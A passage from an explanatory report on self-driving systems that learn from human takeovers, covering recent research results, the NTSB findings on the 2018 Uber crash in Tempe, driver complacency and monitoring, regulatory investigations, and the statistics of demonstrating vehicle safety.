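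All three teams tested on Bench2Drive, a set of challenging routes in CARLA. The driving score again combines route completion with obeying traffic rules, and a run succeeds if the car finishes on time without a violation.

| Method | Who took over | Driving score before and after | Success before and after | Test routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | Rule-based program | 61.82 → 71.39 | 25.35% → 40.83% | 220 |
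| TakeVLA | Rule-based program | 84.79 → 89.72 | 64.84% → 73.73% | 220 |
| CoReVLA | Human drivers | 53.26 → 72.18 | 20% → 50% | Small subset |

The rows don't show which method is best, because the original models differed and CoReVLA was tested on far fewer routes, which makes its scores more variable. Its success rates are consistent with a test of ten routes, which would mean it completed three more than before. Fang and colleagues compare these results with other models' scores on the full benchmark, so their claim to have beaten those models isn't well supported.

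TakeAD improved for four rounds of driving and retraining, then levelled off. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original model, which detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't recognise their colour. More corrections at red lights therefore can't teach it a rule that depends on the colour.

TakeVLA's results support paying attention to the time before a takeover. After one round, adding the warning sentences raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but the driving score rose by only half a point. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit a road user ahead if neither changed speed.

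TakeVLA did best when takeover data made up 20% of the training samples and worst when it made up all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute the worst result to the loss of earlier skills, which a moderate share of takeover data avoids.

### Practising on failures that nobody corrected

Developers can also find a model's mistakes without relying on takeovers. In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched driving logs for scenes that their model handled badly, whether or not anyone had taken over. Six of them work at Huawei, which supplies driving systems to carmakers.

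Their software first replays each logged scene with the model in control and marks those in which the car hits something or leaves the road. It rebuilds the marked scenes with Gaussian splatting, as Ren and colleagues did for their test. A separate network then generates different behaviour for the other road users, so one recorded cut-in can become hundreds of variants in which the other driver gives way or drives aggressively.

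The driving model trains in these scenes with reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress, keeping a safe distance and driving smoothly. Training also includes ordinary driving data and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that the model keeps its existing skills.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of practice on 288 difficult scenes from nuPlan. A car succeeded in a scene if it went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

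| Post-training | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.71 |
| RL on recorded rare scenes | 73.35% | 51.86 |
| RL on synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 |
| RL with interactive simulation | 77.96% | 56.74 |
| The same, with varied traffic | 88.89% | 47.66 |

Training on recorded scenes alone did not improve the success rate. Synthetic replays made the car safer but greatly reduced its forward progress. The complete method achieved a similar success rate without this loss of progress.

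The team also estimates that matching the improvement with more recorded driving would require roughly ten times as much initial training data. That estimate is extrapolated far beyond the data, since the model started from about 50,000 scenes and the largest comparison used 103,000.

To test post-training at production scale, the researchers used a model from Huawei's driving system that had been trained on over 80,000 hours of driving in more than 100 cities. In simulation, post-training reduced collisions in 643 difficult cut-in cases by 45.5%, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%, and collisions at intersections by 24.1%. The published text gives only these relative reductions, so a fall of 45.5% could mean that 11 collisions became 6 or that 110 became 60.

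The same system also drove about 200 km on roads in Shanghai. The retrained model needed no takeovers, while the original needed one, when it tried to accelerate as another car moved into its lane. The road test shows that the retrained model can drive a real car through city traffic. But if the two models were equally good and drove the same distance, a single takeover would be equally likely to happen with either, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the retrained model is safer.

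### Real corrections or simulated practice

Ren and colleagues argue for learning from real corrections because improvements in a simulator may not carry over to the road. Training in a simulator also depends on someone writing a reward, whereas a correction shows what a person wanted in that situation. Their training needs no reconstructed scenes or new manual labels, so a carmaker with existing logs could update its model fairly cheaply.

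Another reason, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that drivers also take over to correct mistakes that aren't dangerous. Li, Chen and colleagues search for collisions and departures from the road, so they would miss a car that safely drives past its turn. A driver would notice that mistake and correct it.

One argument for simulated practice is that dangerous events are rare. Even a large fleet may record a particular kind of near-collision only a few times, and each log shows only one way the other driver behaved. RL on recorded scenes did poorly, but the same rare scenes were more useful once the model could practise interactively, which supports this argument. A simulated search also doesn't rely on drivers to notice mistakes or react in time.

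Gao and colleagues give a related reason for using a program instead of human drivers: it behaves consistently and can supply as many corrections as needed. This makes their experiments easier to control, but it also removes the delays and unnecessary takeovers that make real logs difficult. Their results therefore don't show that TakeVLA would work with real drivers.

Li, Chen and colleagues report that their simulated images deteriorate when the car moves far from the recorded path, and that their traffic model doesn't capture pedestrians and cyclists well. Their search finds only the kinds of failure that already appear in the logs. Repeated rounds of post-training made their smaller model's driving unstable, whereas TakeAD and TakeVLA improved over several rounds.

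The choice between takeovers and simulation depends largely on whether drivers' errors or simulators' errors do more harm, and none of these studies measures both on the same car. Real corrections have an advantage for missed turns and poor lane choices because they show the driver's intention and involve little danger. A fleet may not supply enough corrections for rare near-collisions, and a few late ones may be a poor guide. A carmaker could use takeovers to find problems and simulation to create variations of them. Ren and colleagues plan to add generated scenarios for extremely rare cases.

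### What companies have disclosed

Tesla says that it recreates takeovers in simulation. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an event page for talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in autumn 2025, describes a simulator that can "reproduce real-world interventions in a generated world". The stated purpose is to test driving models consistently on difficult cases. The page also says that Tesla selects training data from millions of customers' cars.

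Takeovers probably influence which data Tesla selects, since they point to situations the model handles badly, but Tesla doesn't say this on the page. It also doesn't say whether the model copies drivers' corrections, learns from them as preferences or receives a penalty when a driver takes over.

Engineers at comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, published *Learning to Drive from a World Model* in 2025. Ren and colleagues cite it when they note that drivers still have to take over from end-to-end models on real cars in some situations. A world model is a learned simulator, so the title suggests training in simulation, but it doesn't establish whether comma.ai uses drivers' takeovers in training.

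Changan has disclosed more, through research papers rather than product announcements. Several of TakeAD's authors work at its subsidiary Chongqing Changan Technology, but that study used only simulated takeovers. Ren and colleagues say they trained on takeovers from production vehicles, but they don't name the make. The cars were plausibly Changan's, since one of the paper's corresponding authors has a Changan email address and the company is based in Chongqing, one of the three cities.

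The paper says that carmakers could deliver such updates to cars over the air. It doesn't say that any customer's car has received one.

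## The Tempe crash and the limits of human supervision

In all the road cases so far, a person watched software that drove acceptably most of the time, and had to notice its mistakes and react within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the person supervising an Uber test vehicle was looking at her phone. The vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

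Uber was not training this vehicle on takeovers. Its software detected and classified objects, predicted their paths and planned around them. The operator could tag a takeover on a tablet and report it to a supervisor. The crash is therefore evidence about the human supervision that the learning methods rely on, rather than about the methods themselves.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's data. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

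| Time before impact | Speed | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Laser scanner registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Classification changes to bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
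| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object partly in the lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Automation switches off | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors registered Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

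Uber had built in the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. If it could not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

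Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Police found in tests that it could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, so from 70 km/h it needed about 21 metres to stop. Full braking at that point might just have prevented the collision, if the brakes had responded immediately.

Removing the delay alone would have helped much less. With the limit of 5 m/s³ still in place, the car would have needed more than a second to reach its strongest permitted braking, and it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which in the same situation would have reduced the speed at impact to between 35 and 40 km/h.

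### A third of the drive looking down

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

Investigators found that streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for an attentive driver to see her. The car was 74 metres away when it came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. This figure is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time available. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at constant speed, so a calculation based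 on distance gives the driver about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

If this vehicle had been learning from takeovers, its log would have contained more than five seconds of apparent approval as it drove toward a pedestrian, then a correction to the steering 0.02 seconds before impact. Moving that correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier, as Ren and colleagues do with late takeovers, might have produced a useful training example, but it could only have helped the vehicle in later encounters with pedestrians.

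The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks found 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash. The company had rewarded her for her performance a few months before the crash.

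Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber then had the driver do this on a simpler tablet so it could put more vehicles on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

### Why people stop watching

The operator had completed this test route in automated mode 73 times. On the previous loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Nothing had happened, and looking away feels safer each time it has no consequences.

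Researchers call this *automation complacency*, meaning that people monitor a system less closely than they should, usually because it seldom fails. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Studies have found the effect in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, so it isn't limited to careless test drivers.

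Better software improves safety less if it also makes the supervisor less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle makes a dangerous mistake every 10 km and its supervisor misses one in 1,000. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 10,000 km. If the software improves to one such mistake every 1,000 km, but the supervisor relaxes and misses one in 50, there is one uncorrected mistake every 50,000 km. The software is 100 times better, but the supervised vehicle is only five times safer. If the supervisor missed more than one in ten, the vehicle would be less safe than before.

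Some failures are hard to notice even for someone who is looking at the road. Researchers for Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme, used a driving simulator to study silent failures, in which the automation stops coping without giving a warning. They combined the results with recordings of real crashes and near-crashes to model when drivers decide to act, brake and steer. *Visual looming*, the growth of an object's image as it comes closer, was important for predicting drivers' responses.

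A simple approximation shows why looming is a late warning:

growth of the image per second ≈ width of the object × closing speed / distance²

When a car approaches a two-metre-wide van at 50 km/h, the van's image in the driver's eye widens by 0.4 degrees per second at 60 metres, 1.8 at 30 metres and 4.0 at 20 metres. This cue is weakest when the driver still has plenty of room, and by 20 metres the car can barely stop in time even if the driver brakes at once.

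Recordings from ordinary roads show how long a takeover takes even with a warning. Pnina Gershon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led research on Super Cruise, a Cadillac system that steers and controls speed on compatible highways without the driver's hands on the wheel. *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021) reported that drivers used the system differently than the researchers expected.

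In one set of recordings, 14 people each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. Over 5,514 miles (8,900 km) with the system on, it gave up control 265 times, or about once every 33 km. Drivers had both hands off the wheel more than three quarters of the time. Takeovers lasted 2.4 seconds on average when both hands were off the wheel, compared with 1.8 seconds when at least one hand was on it. At 110 km/h, a car travels 73 metres in 2.4 seconds.

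In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) treated taking hands off the wheel and handling electronic devices as signs of disengagement from driving. They noted that the few studies of real-world use suggest drivers may struggle to monitor partial automation adequately. Hands-free designs make hand position a less useful sign of disengagement, so the car has to rely on monitoring drivers' eyes.

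Trained safety drivers still catch many problems. People initiated three quarters of the 159,840 test-vehicle disengagements analysed by Boggs and colleagues, as cited in De Winter (2021). De Winter takes this to mean that safety drivers act before the automation has recognised a problem. Some of those takeovers were probably precautions, but a vehicle that relied only on its own requests for help would have missed the problems behind the rest.

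### What a second and a half means at 50 km/h

If a driver at 50 km/h needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and reach the brake, the car covers 21 metres before it begins to slow. The table adds the braking distance at 5 m/s², and the last column shows how far the front wheels could turn without the car leaving its lane in those 1.5 seconds.

| Speed | Distance in 1.5 s | Braking distance | Total | Largest safe wheel angle |
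|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4 m | 1 m | 5 m | 16° |
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 7 m | 19 m | 1.7° |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 19 m | 40 m | 0.6° |
| 72 km/h | 30 m | 40 m | 70 m | 0.3° |

The wheel angles follow from the approximate distance a car moves sideways when its front wheels turn by an angle δ:

sideways distance = ½ × (speed² × δ / wheelbase) × time²

The angles in the table are calculated for a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and 0.85 metres of free space on each side, about what a car 1.8 metres wide has in a 3.5-metre lane. The safe angle is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 50 km/h it is one twenty-fifth of the safe angle at 10 km/h.

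A safety driver's reaction time matters for any policy that explores with random actions. At the 10 km/h top speed of Wayve's Twizy, the safety driver had time to correct even a large steering error. At 50 km/h, an error of just over half a degree that lasts 1.5 seconds takes the car over the lane marking before the driver has reacted. Errors that change direction every tenth of a second largely cancel out, but Wayve's exploration noise persisted from one step to the next.

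Limiting the noise to half a degree would keep the car in its lane longer, but the policy would then try almost no new actions. Random steering also makes real failures harder to recognise, because a driver who has watched the car twitch for hours has less reason to treat the next twitch as a fault.

At road speed, developers therefore need another source of variety. They can let the policy explore in a simulator or train it offline on logs, as Ren and colleagues do. They can also let it drive without added noise and learn from its unintended mistakes, though a half-trained policy will still make many of them.

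### Two people, or a camera

After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in its vehicles. The NTSB regarded this person as both an additional observer and a reminder to the driver to do the job. If two people each miss one dangerous mistake in 50, and their lapses are independent, both miss only one in 2,500. The real benefit is smaller because two people on the same uneventful drive get bored together, and each may trust the other to watch. The crash shows what can happen without a second operator, but a single crash can't establish how many crashes a second operator prevents.

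Uber also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. If such a camera had reacted after three seconds in Tempe, it would have sounded seven times in the last three minutes. The last chime, during the final glance, would have come about three seconds before impact and would have left the operator nearly two seconds to start braking. The repeated reports might have mattered more than the chimes, since a supervisor could have ended the drive before the car reached Herzberg.

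Production cars show the limits of this approach. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. According to the journalist David Shepardson, neither driver tried to brake, and the NTSB found that Ford's driver monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction. Ford pointed out that one driver was impaired by alcohol. The NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

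A camera can measure where a driver is looking, but much less reliably whether the driver has understood the danger, because someone can face the road while thinking about something else. Gaze data would still be useful for a vehicle that learns from takeovers, because developers could avoid treating a stretch without a takeover as approval of the vehicle's driving if the driver was looking elsewhere.

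### Lower speeds and a separate brake

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed, a car travels 17 metres during a 1.5-second reaction and then stops in about 7 metres if it can brake as hard as the one in Tempe. At 72 km/h, those distances are 30 and 22 metres. Unlike better training or stricter phone policies, speed and area limits protect people even when the supervisor is slow, but they also prevent the vehicle from learning about faster roads.

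The best evidence in the Tempe case concerns the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The two companies solved both problems after the crash.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car avoided her, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

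These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system covered pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

A brake of this kind can run beneath a learned policy, as a separate system that the policy cannot override. If the policy is not penalized when the brake activates, it may learn to drive toward obstacles and rely on the brake to stop the car. Treating each activation as a takeover would avoid this. The driver must not be able to switch the brake off either. Shepardson reports that drivers could do so in Ford's cars while BlueCruise was in use.

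Uber's revised software did better still in a simulation of the crash, braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber ran the simulation after learning what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual situation. An independent brake is valuable because it doesn't rely on the main software to recognise the problem.

### Supervising from a distance

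A remote supervisor sees the road through cameras and a data connection. If sending the video and the reply takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the person reacts. The connection may also fail when it is needed, and a person supervising several cars can watch only one at a time.

Remote staff are better suited to advising a vehicle that has already stopped safely, for example on how to get past a blocked lane. As with the robots that ask for help, this works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help. In Tempe the software did so 1.2 seconds before impact, when a remote supervisor could have done almost nothing.

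### Telling the driver what the car has recognised

An attentive supervisor still has to guess what the software will do next. Kenny (2024) presents the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which explains a learned planner's behaviour using concepts people understand. Researchers from MIT and the autonomous-vehicle company Motional tested it on a real self-driving car. The explanations improved the driver's mental model of the car, making its behaviour easier to predict.

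An explanation that merely sounds plausible could give the driver false confidence. Kenny reports that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful, meaning that the concepts they name influence the planner's decisions, and that adding them doesn't make the car drive worse. Motional announced the method's publication in *Nature*. MIT News gives the example of a car that brakes for no apparent reason and blocks an emergency vehicle.

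In Tempe, a display that kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" might have alerted an attentive driver, but it would not have helped one who was watching television. Reading a display also takes the driver's eyes off the road, so showing that it improves safety would require evidence of earlier or better takeovers, not just better predictions.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

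Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. Its cameras can lose visibility in sun glare, fog or dust, and a separate function is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD gives drivers enough warning.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. It began a more detailed engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis mainly examines whether the function detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in a July 2026 letter.

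The trade publication Just Auto reports that NHTSA has linked nine incidents to the problem, including one fatal crash, and is examining six more. In several of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine. An engineering analysis is a step toward a possible recall, but it doesn't establish that a defect exists.

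A second NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations with FSD engaged, mostly at intersections. The driver may get no alert in these cases, because the car carries out a wrong manoeuvre just as it would a correct one. In June 2026 the agency opened another inquiry after a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a resident. According to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), the driver told deputies that he had been using automated driving assistance, but his statement alone doesn't show what the system was doing.

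After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB criticised the lack of federal guidelines for systems that drivers must supervise. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to automatically notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so NHTSA would have to impose any requirement.

### When the supervisor leaves the car

Robotaxi companies usually begin with a human supervisor on board. In April 2025, Tesla announced that employees in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area were using a supervised ride-hailing service that had completed over 1,500 trips and 15,000 miles, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Wayve and Uber's London service also started with safety operators. Waymo, by contrast, began offering the public rides without a safety driver around Phoenix in 2020.

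When a company removes the safety driver, it also loses the takeovers, so no one in the car shows the system what it should have done. The company can still learn from remote staff's advice, from collisions and near misses, and from failures it finds in simulation.

Rules for test drivers have differed widely between neighbouring states. California's 2012 autonomous vehicle law requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take over immediately. Companies also need a permit, and the NTSB counted 62 permit holders in 2019.

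Arizona did not require Uber to apply before testing there. A 2015 executive order required only that someone inside or outside the vehicle be able to direct its movement if necessary. Another order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required companies that tested *without* a person on board to submit a written statement on safety and legal compliance. The state had no process for checking these statements. Companies that kept a person in the car didn't have to submit one, so Arizona treated that person as a safeguard without checking whether they were watching.

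The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting permission to test. It also asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time. By late 2019 only 16 developers had done so, about a quarter of the number with permits in California.

### People who did not agree to the test

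Supporters of public-road testing can point to the harm human drivers already cause. In testimony to the US Senate after the Tempe investigation, the NTSB cited 36,560 road deaths in 2018, most of them linked to human error, and said automated vehicles could reduce the number significantly. Developers also can't discover everything in a simulator or on a closed course. The Tianjin vehicle, for example, needed far more takeovers once it encountered more pedestrians and cyclists. Teenagers are also allowed to learn to drive among other people, with an instructor beside them.

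Unlike the operator, who is paid and has agreed to take part in a test, a pedestrian like Herzberg has not consented. She could not have known that the approaching car depended on an operator who was looking at a phone. Other road users bear part of the risk and can avoid it only by staying off the road, while the company gets the data and much of the commercial benefit. The comparison with learner drivers is also limited, because a fleet can repeat the same mistake in many places, and a vehicle that updates its policy while driving may behave differently from one hour to the next.

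Companies cannot get individual consent from everyone on a street, and nobody asks for it in ordinary traffic. The public can set conditions through its representatives and check that companies meet them. The permit process is therefore ethically important, and it was the weakest part of Arizona's arrangements. Even when there is an investigation, outsiders may learn little. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page about the first Tesla investigation were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

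Testing is easiest to justify when the policy stays fixed during each drive, the speed is low, an independent brake is active and someone checks that the driver is watching. A supervised vehicle may then add little to the risk people already accept from traffic. Having the policy try random actions at 50 km/h is much harder to justify, because the developer would be adding errors on purpose.

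## Measuring whether a retrained vehicle is more reliable

Suppose a test vehicle needs ten takeovers per 1,000 km in March and, after retraining, five per 1,000 km in July. The software may have improved, but the rate could also have fallen because the vehicle had trained on the test route, traffic was lighter in the school holidays, or the safety driver had become more tolerant.

The takeover rate depends on both the vehicle and the person:

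takeovers = problems × share of problems the driver corrects + unnecessary takeovers

Suppose that in March the vehicle has eight problems per 1,000 km, and the driver corrects all of them and takes over twice more without need. In July it still has eight problems, but a more relaxed driver corrects only five and never takes over needlessly. The takeover rate has halved, from ten to five per 1,000 km, but the vehicle is no better and three problems now go uncorrected. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that, for robots in general, fewer interventions may save effort but can also mean that people are withholding help the robot needs. A driver who stops paying attention, as in Tempe, also lowers the rate.

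### A trial that separates the explanations

The simplest safeguard is to keep testing the old version alongside the new one.

| Alternative explanation | How a trial can check it |
|---|---|
| Familiar route | Test on roads that are not in the training data and report those results separately |
| Easier conditions | Draw lots before each trip to decide which version drives, on the same roads and days |
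| More tolerant driver | Don't tell the driver which version is running, and have reviewers count problems in the recordings |

Choosing at random which version to drive spreads weather, traffic and drivers' moods evenly over the two versions. Neither the driver nor the people who review the recordings should know which version was used. The reviewers can find problems that the driver let pass. Their review matters even in a blind trial, because a driver may still recognise the new version by how it brakes.

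Such a trial needs a lot of driving. If takeovers are independent of each other, each version has to cover roughly

6.2 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

kilometres, where r₁ and r₂ are the old and new takeover rates per kilometre. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A fall from one takeover per 100 km to one per 200 km requires about 3,700 km with each version. A fall of only 20% requires about 28,000 km. If takeovers are a hundred times rarer to begin with, both distances are a hundred times longer.

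### What 100 km without a takeover proves

Developers often report a drive without any takeovers. If takeovers occur independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is about e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After 100 km without a takeover, the statistical *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound of 3 takeovers per 100 km, or one every 33 km. A vehicle that needs help every 33 km on average would still complete 100 km without a takeover about one time in 20. Wayve's Twizy drove 250 metres without help in 2018, which gives a bound of one takeover every 83 metres.

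In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to deaths. They worked at RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

or 442 million km, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

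Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was *better* than human drivers. The second row of the table gives this distance for a fleet whose true rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
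| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release and that developers also need simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that releasing imperfect vehicles, rather than waiting for certainty, could improve them faster and save more lives overall, but also that a crash could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

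Some fleets now cover distances that were out of reach in 2016. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At the 2013 rates, human drivers would have had about 47 reported injuries and less than one death over that distance. That is enough driving to compare injuries meaningfully, provided the roads are similar, but not deaths.

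### When the software changes between drives

Lorenzo Strigini, in a comment quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Each update to a vehicle that learns from takeovers changes the system, so the first part of that assumption doesn't hold.

Suppose a company releases 12 versions a year and each drives a million km without a serious crash. All 12 million km together give an upper bound on the crash rate of one per 4 million km. Using only the current version's million km gives a bound of one per 333,000 km. The company can count the earlier driving only if it assumes that no update made the vehicle worse, which is what it is trying to find out. With online learning, the policy may change several times an hour, so no version accumulates much driving.

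The second half of the assumption fails when a vehicle moves to new roads or conditions. Failures may also not be independent, because all the cars in a fleet run the same software. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo vehicles stopped in the road. The fleet's many earlier trips past working lights provided little evidence of how the cars would handle a blackout.

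### The shrinking supply of corrections

Kendall and colleagues noted in 2018 that takeovers become rarer as a vehicle improves. When takeovers are a tenth as frequent, each new correction requires ten times as much driving.

| Average distance between takeovers | Driving for 100 new corrections | Driving without a takeover to demonstrate this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 10,000 km | 300 km |
| 1,000 km | 100,000 km | 3,000 km |
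| 10,000 km | 1 million km | 30,000 km |
| 100,000 km | 10 million km | 300,000 km |

The corrections also become more varied. Suppose a vehicle misjudges parked vans once every 100 km, temporary lane markings once every 10,000 km and fallen loads once every million km. After 10,000 km, its log contains about 100 examples with vans, one with lane markings and probably none with a fallen load. Retraining can fix the problem with vans, which cuts takeovers by 99%, but the next 10,000 km will then produce only about one correction.

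Some very rare failures have causes that nobody would think to test for. In October 2021, a test vehicle from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to a finding cited by the California State Assembly, tiny rounding errors had made a diagnostic check report the wrong location. The automated system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

A large fleet can make up for some of the shortage. If 10,000 production cars each drive 30 km a day with the system on, they cover 300,000 km a day. At a rate of one takeover per 10,000 km, they produce about 30 takeovers a day, but many of those takeovers will be late or unnecessary.

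### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public figures on takeovers came from California. Under the state's 2018 rules, companies with a testing permit had to report each year how far their vehicles drove in autonomous mode, how often they disengaged and why.

According to the California State Assembly, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the department's former rule more broadly, as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Since the two official descriptions differ, companies probably also interpreted the rule differently.

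Even under the narrower definition, someone has to decide whether safety required a takeover. Developers can simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, as Kalra and Paddock mention. A company that reported only takeovers where the simulation ended in a crash would report far fewer than one that included every precautionary takeover. Companies also chose their own roads, so one vehicle might have spent the year on quiet suburban streets and another in central San Francisco. The reports covered only driving under a testing permit, not under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

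The DMV ended these reports in new regulations approved on 28 April 2026, on the grounds that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers had argued for replacing them with reports of system failures, to avoid the work of reporting routine deactivations. Companies now have to report the miles they drive and three kinds of event:

- system failures that cause a test driver to take over
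- immobilisations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it
- hard braking by vehicles under a testing permit, defined as a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that reduces speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more

Some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

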